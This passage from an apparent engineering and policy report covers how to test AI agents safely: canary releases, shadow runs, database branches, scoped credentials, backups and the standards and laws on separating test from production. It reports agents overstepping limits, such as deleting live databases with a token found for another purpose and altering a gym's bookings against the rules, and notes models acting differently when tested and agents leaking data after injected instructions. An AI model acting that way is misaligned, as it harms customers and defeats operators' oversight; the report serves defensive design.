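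Tests can also mislead because some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

### The case for testing in production

Charity Majors has argued for years that teams put too much effort into staging and too little into making production safe to test in. She wrote in a conference abstract, "Time spent interacting with nonprod systems is wasted time." She thinks most interesting problems appear only with real data, real users and real load. She adds that separate environments teach engineers to take dangerous shortcuts and "run terrifying commands". This worry is reasonable, because a person who resets a test database every day may eventually type the same command in the wrong window.

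Majors also argues that testing before release soon brings diminishing returns. In Increment, she estimates that teams catch 80% of bugs with 20% of the effort, but she gives no source. Her company, Honeycomb, extended the argument to AI in 2026. *Production Is Where the Rigor Goes* compares test suites to flight simulators and production to flying a real plane, and says teams will need faster feedback from production because AI agents write code so quickly. Honeycomb sells tools for observing production, so it benefits if teams agree. The comparison also supports staging, because pilots can practise emergencies in a simulator without endangering passengers.

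Rantil, in *On staging environments*, would rather have no staging environment, because it costs money, slows developers down and gives them a false sense of safety. Cindy Sridharan, whom Karow quotes in a talk, sees some use in staging but thinks many organisations rely on it too much and have no other test before a full release. For AI models, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study whose title quotes a practitioner: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

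Majors is more cautious than her sharpest remarks suggest. In her slides, *YES, I test in production. And so should you* (Majors, 2018), she warns that testing in production is no excuse to skimp on testing. In *Increment*, she says that all responsible teams test both before release and in production. She also observes that people tolerate the least risk close to stored data, especially users' records and billing, so even her account supports taking the most care with customer records.

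### How to test on live users

Suppose an online shop wants to replace its AI support agent, which answers questions and issues refunds, with a new version. The shop can use three techniques, one after another.

#### Feature flags

A feature flag is a setting that determines which version of a program a user gets. The team installs the new agent alongside the old one with the flag off, so nothing changes for customers. It then switches the flag on for its own staff, and later for some customers. If the new agent causes problems, the team can switch the flag off without reinstalling anything.

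Once everyone is using the new version, the team should remove the old code and retire the flag. Knight Capital's 2012 loss began when the firm reused a flag that could still switch on a function it had stopped using nine years earlier.

#### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the system sends a copy of each live request to the new version but uses only the old version's reply. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* recommends this for comparing the two versions before a release. For the shop, the old agent would keep answering customers, while the new agent's replies would go into a log for the team to review.

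An agent with tools needs more care because discarding its reply doesn't undo its actions. If both agents issue a refund, the customer gets paid twice. The team must therefore record the new agent's refund requests without carrying them out. It must also give the agent an invented result, such as "refund completed", so the rest of the conversation may differ from real use. Google similarly warns that copied traffic is a poor way to identify risks in systems that store changing data.

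#### Canary releases

In a canary release, the new version sends real replies and refunds to a small share of customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new agents at 1–5% and tracking measures such as the error rate and how often a person has to take over. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends trying changes to a model's instructions on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours.

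The team compares customers on the new version with the rest over the same period. If the results are similar, it gives the new version to more customers, and if the new version does worse, it goes back to the old one. The team should normally keep each customer on one version, because a reply from the new agent could affect what the customer asks the old one and make the comparison less reliable.

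The team also has to measure the two versions separately, because the overall error rate can hide a fault in the new one. In Google's example, 5% of traffic goes to a new version that fails on 20% of requests. The overall error rate is only 1% (5% × 20%), which might look like ordinary variation.

Rare faults are harder to catch. Suppose the shop's agent handles 20,000 requests a day and makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 requests. A 1% canary handles 400 requests in two days, so the chance of seeing the mistake is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰, or about 4%. The team would probably see no serious mistakes and release the agent to everyone, and the mistake would then happen about twice a day.

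### What a 1% release can limit

A small release limits harm only if the harm stays with the users who receive the release. Suppose the shop has 100,000 customers who each make one request, and the canary covers 1,000 of them.

If every reply from the new agent is faulty, the canary harms 1,000 customers instead of the 100,000 that a full release would harm. Majors's argument works best for this kind of fault.

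Now suppose the agent can delete the orders database. All the customers share it, so one deletion harms all 100,000, including the 99,000 who never dealt with the new agent. If each request independently has a chance q of causing a deletion, the chance of at least one deletion in n requests is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance of a deletion per request | Chance during the canary (1,000 requests) | Chance if everyone gets the agent (100,000 requests) | Customers harmed by one deletion |
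|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 100,000 |

The canary makes a deletion less likely during the trial but doesn't reduce the damage if one happens. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 9.5% chance of a deletion that harms 100,000 customers, so the average harm during the canary is about 9,500 customers. That is more than nine times the harm from an agent that gets every reply wrong.

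The canary is also a poor way to discover this fault. At the same rate, it has about a 90% chance of finishing without a deletion, and the team would then release the agent to everyone and almost certainly lose the database. Otherwise, the team would discover the fault by losing the database during the trial. The chance of finding the fault before full release may be even lower, because an agent's mistakes tend to cluster in particular situations, and a short canary may never include the one that leads to the deletion.

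Google notes that a canary may share data stores with the rest of the system, so a bad canary can harm users outside it. It also notes that its calculation of canary risk leaves out incidents such as data leaks. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that returning to the old version restores the agent's configuration but cannot undo irreversible external actions.

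If the agent's credential works only for the orders of the customer it is serving, a deletion can harm only that customer, and a 1% canary limits the damage to about 1%. If the team has a backup that the agent can't reach, and has practised restoring it, a deletion causes an outage and the loss of recent changes instead of the loss of all the data.

The same reasoning applies to other risks:

| Risk | Does a small release limit the damage? | What the team needs first |
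|---|---|---|
| Wrong or confusing answers | Yes | A measurement that would reveal them |
| Flattery that users enjoy | Yes, but the team may not notice it and may widen the release | A specific test, and testers whose doubts can stop a release |
| Slow or failed requests | Usually, unless the new version overloads something that everyone shares | A limit on how much load it can create |
| Wrong refunds or emails | It limits the number, but the team may be unable to take them back | A cap on amounts and numbers, or human approval |
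| Deletion or corruption of shared data | No | No permission to do it, or a tested backup out of the agent's reach |
| Disclosure of all customers' records | No | No access to records beyond those the task needs |

The team has to contain the last two risks before the agent handles its first live request, and before any shadow run in which the agent's tools can reach real records. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for safety-critical network systems, with shadow runs first and a canary only after the team has bounded the risk. If the agent has to delete shared data, the team can first test it on a disposable copy, such as a database branch.

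## How is a test environment for an AI agent built?

A sound design gives the agent a disposable copy of the database and a credential that works only on that copy, so the agent can try anything without changing production. A person then approves a list of the proposed changes, and a separate program with its own credentials applies them to the live system. Copying the database is now fairly easy, but making the copy realistic without giving the agent every customer's records is harder.

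### One migration, from the copy to the live table

Suppose the online shop that wants to sell in euros asks an agent to add a currency column to its live orders table. Each of the table's ten million existing orders needs a currency, and the column must be compulsory so that no future order can lack one.

| Step | Who does it | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the database | The release pipeline | Production and the copy |
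| Write and try the migration | The agent | Only the copy |
| Compare the copy before and after | The pipeline, with checks that an engineer wrote | Only the copy |
| Approve or reject the listed changes | An engineer | The list and the migration file |
| Back up production and apply the migration | The pipeline | Production, plus permission to add backups but not delete them |

The agent's first attempt fails on the copy because the new column is required but has no default value. The agent then gives the column a default of "USD", which is correct for the old orders because the shop has only sold in dollars. This version works, and the agent runs the shop's tests on it.

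The pipeline now compares the copy before and after the agent's changes. The number of orders and the sum of their totals should be the same, the other columns should be unchanged, and every order should have a currency. These checks would catch an agent that got its first version to work by emptying the table. An engineer should write them, because an agent that misunderstands the task may repeat the mistake in its own checks. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for repairing a failed data job, in which an engineer supplies the acceptance criteria and the platform runs them independently of the agent.

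The engineer's list shows one new column, "USD" on ten million orders, and no deletions. A person may still see a problem the checks missed. If the default stays, a bug in the checkout code could record a euro order as dollars without causing an error. So the engineer asks for another migration to remove the default once the new checkout code is running everywhere.

After approval, the pipeline backs up production and confirms that the live table still has the structure the agent worked from. It then runs exactly the file that the engineer approved.

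### How a database branch works, and what it costs

A full copy of a large database can take hours to make and doubles the storage. A database branch is a writable copy that avoids most of that time and storage by sharing unchanged data with the original, a method called copy-on-write. When somebody changes data in the branch or the original, the system writes a new version there and leaves the other unchanged.

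The system copies data in whole blocks, so a small change can take up more space than the changed data itself. Suppose an order takes 200 bytes and a block holds 40 orders. The shop's ten million orders fill 250,000 blocks, or about 2 GB. If the agent changes 1% of the orders, scattered at random, the chance that a given block has no changed orders is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The branch therefore needs its own copy of about a third of the table. If a migration rewrites every order, the branch needs at least as much space as the whole table.

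The agent's migration needs much less extra storage than that, because PostgreSQL can store a fixed default once instead of writing it into each order. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a comparison of Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting service, and Dolt, a database modelled on the version-control program Git. On a task that added columns with a fixed default, Neon used 4.7 MB of extra storage and Dolt, which writes the value into every row, used 94.1 MB. On a task that added columns and filled them with data, Neon used 4.0 GB and Dolt 93.1 MB. These figures allow only a rough comparison, because Neon's storage statistics lag and the two systems had completed different numbers of steps.

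The same study found a trade-off between creating branches quickly and querying them quickly. Neon starts a separate computer process for each branch, which kept queries fast but made creating a branch 25 times slower than in Dolt. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but some of its reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. None of the six systems completed all five simulated workloads within two hours. In several workloads, Neon reached its limit of 20 live branches.

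These limits hardly matter for the shop's migration, which needs one branch or a few, but they matter more when many agents work at once or one agent tries many alternatives. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and reversed their work 50 times as often.

Branching can be much faster in systems built for analysis, which store data in files that never change. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *GitLake* that 95% of new branches took no more than about 80 milliseconds, even with hundreds of thousands of branches a week. Three of the six authors work for Bauplan, which makes the system.

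### Credentials and network limits

The agent's password should work only on its branch. The agent shouldn't have the hosting provider's key, because such a key can often delete the live database too, as happened at PocketOS. The pipeline can create the branch and give the agent only an address and a short-lived password. The agent should run in a sandbox that contains the project's code but no other files from the developer's computer, since those may include old credentials.

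The sandbox's network should block everything except a short list of destinations, such as the branch, a store of software packages and the model provider. A live password that ends up in the sandbox by mistake is then useless there, and an agent can less easily send customer data elsewhere, for instance after reading a malicious instruction on a web page.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a related rule on recorded agent runs. Once an agent had read data, the rule required approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The rule would have stopped all 29 of these actions for approval, while a simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have stopped 18.

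The extra protection added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. However, both rules required approval about 1.6 times per run, which may be often enough for people to start approving without looking. All 11 additional catches depended on treating a web page visit as a way for data to leave. The recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result may not apply to current agents.

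Sandbox limits can also be too tight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, and in 41 of them the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and the agent program then offered to run the command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers like this push people to switch the sandbox off. A team should try its limits on ordinary tasks before relying on them.

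A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, much as a branch does for tables. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

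### Reviewing the changes before they happen

As the DataTalks.Club accident showed, a reviewer needs a list of exactly what a command will change. For a database, the list should give the tables and columns affected, the number of rows, and any deletions.

The pipeline must also apply the same changes that the person reviewed. Terraform, for example, can save a plan to a file and apply that exact file later. It rejects the plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. For migrations, a pipeline can record a fingerprint of the approved file and stop if the file no longer matches.

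Approval protects production only if the agent's changes cannot go ahead without it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an action may still be possible after a reviewer has rejected it. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) recommends removing the agent's permission to merge its branch into the live data, so that it cannot bypass human review.

Sheng and colleagues expect human review to become the bottleneck, because agents can produce proposals faster than people can check them. Automated checks help by rejecting bad proposals before anyone reads them. A team could also review new columns quickly and spend more time on changes that delete or rewrite data. Approving everything in a hurry would be worse than either approach, because the team would wrongly believe it had a safeguard.

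### Undoing a change

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action must already have permission to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup satisfies only the first condition, so restoring one can't undo an email that a customer has read or recover a payment.

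Restoring an old state can also destroy newer data. If the shop backs up its database at 2 pm and restores that backup at 3 pm, it loses an hour of orders. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, removing a table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but erased a row that somebody had added later. It is usually safer to restore the backup into a separate database and copy back only the data that the migration damaged.

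An agent can undo changes more freely on its own branch. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that saves the old values of any rows a command is about to change. It can then reverse the command and reset the files in the agent's sandbox to the same moment. If only the database were reset, the agent might be left with a report describing changes that no longer exist. The system added 3% to the completion time on 50 tasks with a PostgreSQL database. It rejects commands it can't reverse, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which is true of a private branch but not of a live orders table.

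Backups of production belong in a separate cloud account that the agent can't reach. The backup pipeline should be able to add backups there but not overwrite or delete them. A backup inside the database offers much weaker protection, because an agent that can delete tables there can delete the backup too. A team should also practise restoring its backups, because they can fail, as GitLab's did.

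A soft delete hides data for a set time before destroying it, which gives people a chance to notice a mistake. Reversing a soft delete is quicker than restoring a backup, but it is only possible until that time ends, and the protection usually covers only certain kinds of deletion.

### Real records or safe ones?

A branch of production prevents the agent from changing live orders, but it still contains every customer's name and address. If the agent uses a hosted model, any record it reads also goes to the model's provider. Test environments are also often less protected than production, so copying real records into one makes them easier to steal.

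A breach at Microsoft shows how much damage a neglected test system can do. Attackers whom the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service got in by trying common passwords on a small number of accounts. One of these, an old account in a test environment, did not require a second login factor, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024). The attackers then found an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems and used it to give their own applications access to employees' mailboxes.

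The break-in began in November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. TechTarget's *Microsoft* reports that the attackers accessed a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including some belonging to senior leaders. They reached the emails through a test application that still had permissions outside the test environment, so masking the test data would not have helped. But if the test environment had also contained real customer records, those would have been protected by the same weak login.

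#### Masking

Masking replaces identifying values, such as names and card numbers, with invented ones. Each value must get the same replacement in every table. If a customer becomes "Customer 4821" in the orders table and "Customer 77" in the payments table, the test system can't match that customer's orders to their payments.

Samudrala (2026), in *Secure ERP Data Provisioning for Financial Control Testing*, warns that masking too much can make tests pass for the wrong reason, because the data no longer triggers the rules under test. Suppose the shop's staff once took 12 orders in Canadian dollars by hand and wrote "CAD" in the comments. Comments can contain personal details, so the masking program blanks them. The agent then cannot tell that these orders are exceptions, and its migration labels them as US dollars.

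Masking too little leaves people identifiable. Someone who knows that a neighbour bought a grand piano last March may find the order even if the name is masked. *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (Tammisto, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also notes the risk that someone will reverse the masking method and recover the original data.

#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is made up of records that a program generates from rules or from patterns in real data. It can supply cases the shop hasn't seen yet, such as a refund on a euro order. But it may miss the odd records that are most likely to break a migration. *Synthetic Data Blueprint (SDB)* (2025) found that synthetic tables could preserve the data's overall structure well while leaving rare extreme values uncertain. A generator can also produce impossible combinations, such as a tax code that doesn't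 exist in the customer's country.

Synthetic records may reveal information about the real records their generator was trained on, so *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) treats preventing such leaks as a separate requirement. Most methods of generating synthetic data also need access to real data at the start. Tammisto and colleagues examined 75 publications for ways to create realistic test data, and keep it up to date, without using real records, and found none that fully met the need. Test data needs updating because it ages. For example, a test of a benefit for parents of newborns stops working once the children in the data are no longer newborns.

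#### Using both kinds of data

The shop can combine these methods. A program on the production side makes a masked copy, adds invented orders for rare cases, and creates the agent's branch from that copy. Once the agent has finished, the pipeline tries the migration on an unmasked branch that the agent can't reach. The pipeline returns only counts and whether each check passed. This tests the migration on all ten million real orders before release without letting the agent read them.

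This arrangement has two weaknesses. Some database error messages quote the row that caused the problem, so the pipeline has to filter them before passing them on. The agent also gets less information about failures. If it learns only that 12 orders failed a check, an engineer may have to look at those orders and describe what is unusual about them.

### What Replit, Railway and Prisma changed

All three companies redesigned their products in ways that address the accidents described earlier. These accounts come from the companies themselves and include no measurement of how many accidents the changes have prevented.

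#### Replit: separate databases

Replit says every application now has a development database, which the agent can change, and a production database, which it can't. The agent can read live data through a read-only copy. When the owner publishes a new version, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, but only after the owner approves them. It flags changes that could remove data and lets the owner try the application on a temporary, migrated copy of production. One change it lists as risky is adding a required field without a default to a table that already has rows, which the agent tried first in the shop example.

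The protection covers only the production database that Replit manages. According to Replit's documentation, an application may use another database if the owner has stored a connection to it. An agent that can use that connection could presumably change the live data. The agent can also see customers' records in the read-only copy. An owner can still approve a harmful migration without reading it carefully.

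When a user copied an application under Replit's earlier system, the copy kept the original's database address, so both used the same database. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after the SaaStr accident.

#### Railway: 48 hours to change one's mind

After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deleting a volume to requests sent by programs, as Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced.

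Railway delays the deletion of volumes, as Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. It records a deletion time, emails the administrators and waits. If someone cancels the deletion, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data on the disk and stops the volume's backups.

Still, the 48 hours can pass over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 pm on Friday, the data is gone by 5 pm on Sunday unless somebody reads the email. Abdelwahab's published code also lets a signal end the wait early, and he doesn't explain who can send one. The delay covers only the deletion of whole volumes, not of the tables inside them.

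#### Prisma 8: no reset, and checks around each step

Prisma 8 has no command for resetting a database, according to Madden. It also no longer needs the kind of shadow database involved in the Wisp accident, because it plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to a database.

Each database also stores its current version, and each migration specifies the version it starts from. If the two versions don't match, Prisma stops before changing anything. If they do match, it checks the database before and after each operation. For a new column, it confirms that the column is missing, adds it, and confirms that it exists. Prisma also labels destructive operations, so a reviewer or an automatic rule can find them easily.

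The version check stops a migration when the settings contain the wrong database address, as Madden says, but only if the two databases are at different versions. If development and production are both at version 12, a migration from version 12 to 13 would presumably run on either. The environment label that Rails stores in a database covers this case better. Prisma's checks also concern the structure of the data more than its meaning, so a migration that labels every old dollar order as euros could pass them.

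An agent may still be able to approve its own deletion of data. Prisma 8's "db update" command stops if a change would destroy data, but an agent can pass the "-y" flag to approve the destructive operations in the current plan. This flag is safer than the older ones, which approved any data loss.

An agent with a live credential can bypass all of this by connecting to the database directly. Madden concedes that no tool can prevent this, and that many developers give agents such credentials because it is convenient. Prisma plans to offer a service that runs migrations remotely and takes a backup just before each one, so neither the developer nor the agent needs a credential that can change production. In July 2026 Madden said the service was coming soon, but only for databases that Prisma hosts. Other teams can get much the same protection now by giving the live credential only to their release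 pipeline.

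## Do standards and laws require the separation?

Some standards and laws require the separation, but none covers every firm that lets an AI agent work on customer records. EU law requires banks and other financial firms to keep test environments separate from production. Businesses that handle payment cards must do the same under contract, and US government agencies must do it for their most critical systems. Most other firms can choose whether to follow a standard. The standards and laws are also generally written for human users, so it is often unclear whether an agent may use its operator's credentials.

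### ISO/IEC 27001: a short rule with flexible guidance

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments* reproduces its one-sentence rule on separation: "Development, testing and production environments shall be separated and secured." Adopting the standard is generally voluntary, though customers often require certification. A certified firm can omit a rule if it justifies doing so in writing.

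A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, explains how to apply the rule. It recommends trying changes in a test or staging environment first, and testing in production only in circumstances that the firm has defined and approved. It also recommends that no single person be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022).

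The guidance leaves each firm to decide how much separation it needs, so two certified firms may have quite different arrangements. It allows that firms sometimes test in production deliberately, for example by releasing a change to a few pilot users. It advises against copying sensitive data into a test environment unless that environment's controls are equivalent to those in production. The firm should authorise and log each copy of live data, and delete the copy as soon as the test is over.

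### NIST SP 800-53: high-impact government systems

US federal agencies select their security controls from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. One entry requires an agency to analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the live system. The separation can be physical or logical, according to myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*. It must be strong enough that tests don't affect the live system and live information doesn't reach the test environment by accident.

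The standard set of controls includes this entry only for high-impact systems, whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. Cloudaware's *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments (H)* also lists it among the controls for the highest level of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use. It is optional for an agency's less critical systems and for private firms with no government work.

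### The payment card standard: no live card numbers in tests

The card companies' security standard, PCI DSS, binds businesses through their contracts with banks and card networks. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3*, which reproduces the standard's wording, requires a business to separate its test environments from production and enforce the separation with access controls, so instructing staff is not enough. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.3* adds that the separation is still needed when production equipment also supports testing.

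A business must also divide roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. A small team whose members do several jobs can use extra procedures instead, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4*.

PCI DSS bans live card numbers from test environments unless the environment is inside the business's protected area for card data and meets every rule that applies there, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5*. Numbers from expired cards aren't necessarily safe, because banks often reissue the same number with a new expiry date. The business has to confirm that a number can't be used for payments or fraud, as The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.5* explains.

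These rules all protect card data, so if an online shop leaves card handling to a payment provider, the orders table its agent might delete could fall outside them.

### DORA: the strictest of the four

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is binding on banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses, as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* summarises. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the details and explains that separation is meant to prevent production data from being accessed, changed or deleted unintentionally or without authorisation. The accidents at SaaStr and PocketOS fit that description well, although neither is a financial firm.

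The main requirements are:

- The separation must take in every component of the environment, including accounts, data and connections.
- A firm may test in production only for a limited time, with a stated reason and approval.
- Test environments may store production data only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form. Unaltered data is allowed for specific tests, for a limited time, if the firm approves this and reports it to its risk managers.
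- The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and carry it out.

In the previous section's design, the online shop tries each migration on an unmasked branch that its agent can't reach. Under the data rule, a bank could do this only through the exception for specific tests. If it did so for every routine migration, its supervisor might reasonably object that the exception had become normal practice.

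Some smaller financial firms follow simplified rules. Advisera's *Article 37* says they must test and approve systems before first use and before changes reach production, but it doesn't specify a separate environment. Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* adds that they must record and verify every change.

DORA applies to technology suppliers mostly through their contracts with financial firms. Regulators directly oversee only the suppliers they designate as critical, according to the Act's introductory text on EUR-Lex. A supplier of coding agents with no financial customers would therefore have no duties under DORA.

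Regulators can also act without a specific rule on test environments. They penalised TSB and Knight Capital under broader duties to control risk, though only after failures had harmed customers or markets.

### The EU AI Act: testing depends on the use

The AI Act's main testing duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. The provider must test such a system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, before putting it on the market or into service. The article on testing doesn't require a staging copy of the customer's live system.

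The Act also lets providers test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. Under the text adopted in 2024, the provider needs an approved plan and, normally, the informed consent of the people involved. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An agent that could permanently delete people's records would be unlikely to meet that condition.

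In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the high-risk duties, including the duty to test before release. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

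The Omnibus also added *Article 60a*, which covers real-world testing of AI in a further group of regulated products, including vehicles and aircraft. These tests must also comply with the existing laws for those products.

The delay makes little difference to the accidents in this report. An agent that maintains an online shop's database isn't doing anything on the high-risk list, so these testing duties wouldn't apply to it in 2028 either.

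### A regulatory sandbox does not isolate anything

The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are legal arrangements that let a firm develop or test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following an agreed plan. If the firm keeps to the plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others.

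The UK's Financial Conduct Authority launched a similar supervised arrangement, AI Live Testing, in 2025. It supports financial firms that are ready to try AI systems in live markets, where the systems may deal with real customers, unlike in a technical sandbox. These firms still need their own technical limits, because a regulator's supervision can't stop an agent from deleting a database.

### What cyber agencies advise about agents

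The most direct official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Organisations cannot be fined for ignoring it because it is only advice.

The agencies recommend testing an agent's behaviour in a sandbox before using it in production, then widening its access and independence in stages. They advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For now, they would limit agents to low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. Many firms already go well beyond that limit by giving coding agents access to customer databases, which is not low-risk and involves sensitive data.

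Most of the detailed advice concerns permissions. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and its credentials should expire when the job is done. A person should approve actions where a mistake would be serious, including deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

This would have helped at PocketOS, where the agent found a long-lasting token made for another purpose. But the advice recommends a sandbox without explaining how closely it should match production or whether it may hold real records.

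The Australian agency repeated the warning in July, advising firms to isolate agents and strictly control how they interact with other systems and environments, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The advice also covers ways to interrupt or halt an agent (Australian Signals Directorate (2026)).

A reported accident at an Australian gym prompted another reminder in August. An AI assistant had changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

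In August 2025, NIST also proposed adapting its SP 800-53 controls to AI, with versions for single agents and for groups of agents.

### If an agent uses its developer's live credential, which rule is broken?

Suppose a developer has a password that allows changes to the live database. The developer gives an agent a task in staging, and the agent finds the password in a file and uses it to alter live orders without anyone having reviewed the change.

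| Text | Is it broken? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Probably, if the firm is certified | The developer could already change both environments without review |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes, on a high-impact government system | Work in the test environment affected the live one, and nobody had analysed the change first |
| PCI DSS | Yes, if the systems fall under the card rules | Access controls failed to separate staging from production, and an unreviewed change went live |
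| DORA | Yes, at a financial firm | The separation did not cover accounts, and nobody independent approved the change |
| EU AI Act's high-risk testing duties | No | Maintaining a database of orders is not a high-risk use |
| The cyber agencies' advice | Yes, but it isn't binding | The agent had no identity of its own and had more access than its task needed |

In the four cases where the firm breaks a standard or law, it would break it in the same way if the developer had typed the command instead of the agent. The firm was at fault before the agent started, because a credential on the staging side worked in production.

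The answer is less clear if the developer is allowed to use the password. Suppose a bank's on-call engineer has approval to repair a live database table and asks an agent to do it with the engineer's own login. This may satisfy the rules on separation and approval, but it is still unclear whether the agent may act under the engineer's name.

The European Commission's rules for financial firms can be read as either allowing or forbidding an AI agent to use an engineer's login. They require unique identification of "natural persons and systems" that access the firm's information. If the agent counts as a system, it needs its own identity. But if it is only a tool, like a text editor, the engineer is the user and the log is correct to name them. The rules also require users to be identifiable for their actions at all times. A log that names the engineer but can't distinguish their commands from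 the agent's arguably defeats the purpose of that requirement. Giving the agent a separate account is safer, and also lets the firm give it fewer permissions than the engineer has.

### Rules that assume a person

Several safeguards work less well when the user is an agent. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends labelling each environment in its menus to reduce mistakes, but an agent that sends commands directly may never see the label. The limit on what a "single person" may change doesn't clearly cover one person running ten agents.

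The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets cybersecurity rules for cloud providers, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses. It defines a user as a legal or natural person with access to a firm's systems, so an AI agent is not a user. However, it also calls for a policy on access by applications, which could cover agents.

Independent approval is another weak point. DORA's rules require the "functions" that approve changes to be independent but don't specify that a person must approve them, so a firm might argue that a second agent is enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but add human approval when the stakes are high. The agencies acknowledge that controls designed for people don't always work for agents.

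### Who is left outside?

A small firm that isn't in finance, doesn't handle card data and has no government customers may not have to follow any of these separation rules. DataTalks.Club, which one person runs, is probably one such firm. Its founder could adopt ISO/IEC 27001 voluntarily, but the cost would be hard to justify for a free course platform.

Such a firm still has legal duties if it holds personal data covered by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It must take appropriate measures to protect the data against accidental loss and destruction, and be able to restore it in good time after an incident. A regulator could treat a missing backup as a breach of the GDPR. But the law doesn't explicitly require a test environment, so the firm has to recognize for itself that its agent needs one.

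Independent review is also impossible for someone who works alone. The rules for cloud providers and marketplaces let very small firms use other measures instead, such as closer monitoring and logging. These may deter an employee from misusing access, but they do little to stop an agent's mistake. Giving the agent its own restricted credential is a better substitute, because it doesn't require a second person.

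## How often is the separation skipped, and why?

Nobody knows what share of firms let AI agents change live data without a separate environment, or how often those agents do damage. Public registries list accidents, but not the agents that ran without causing any. The reasons for skipping the separation are better documented. A second environment costs money and takes work every month, while the loss it guards against may never happen, or may fall on somebody else.

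### What the registries count

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and press reports. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In 92 of these records, no attacker triggered the failure, and 87 of those 92 failures did real harm.

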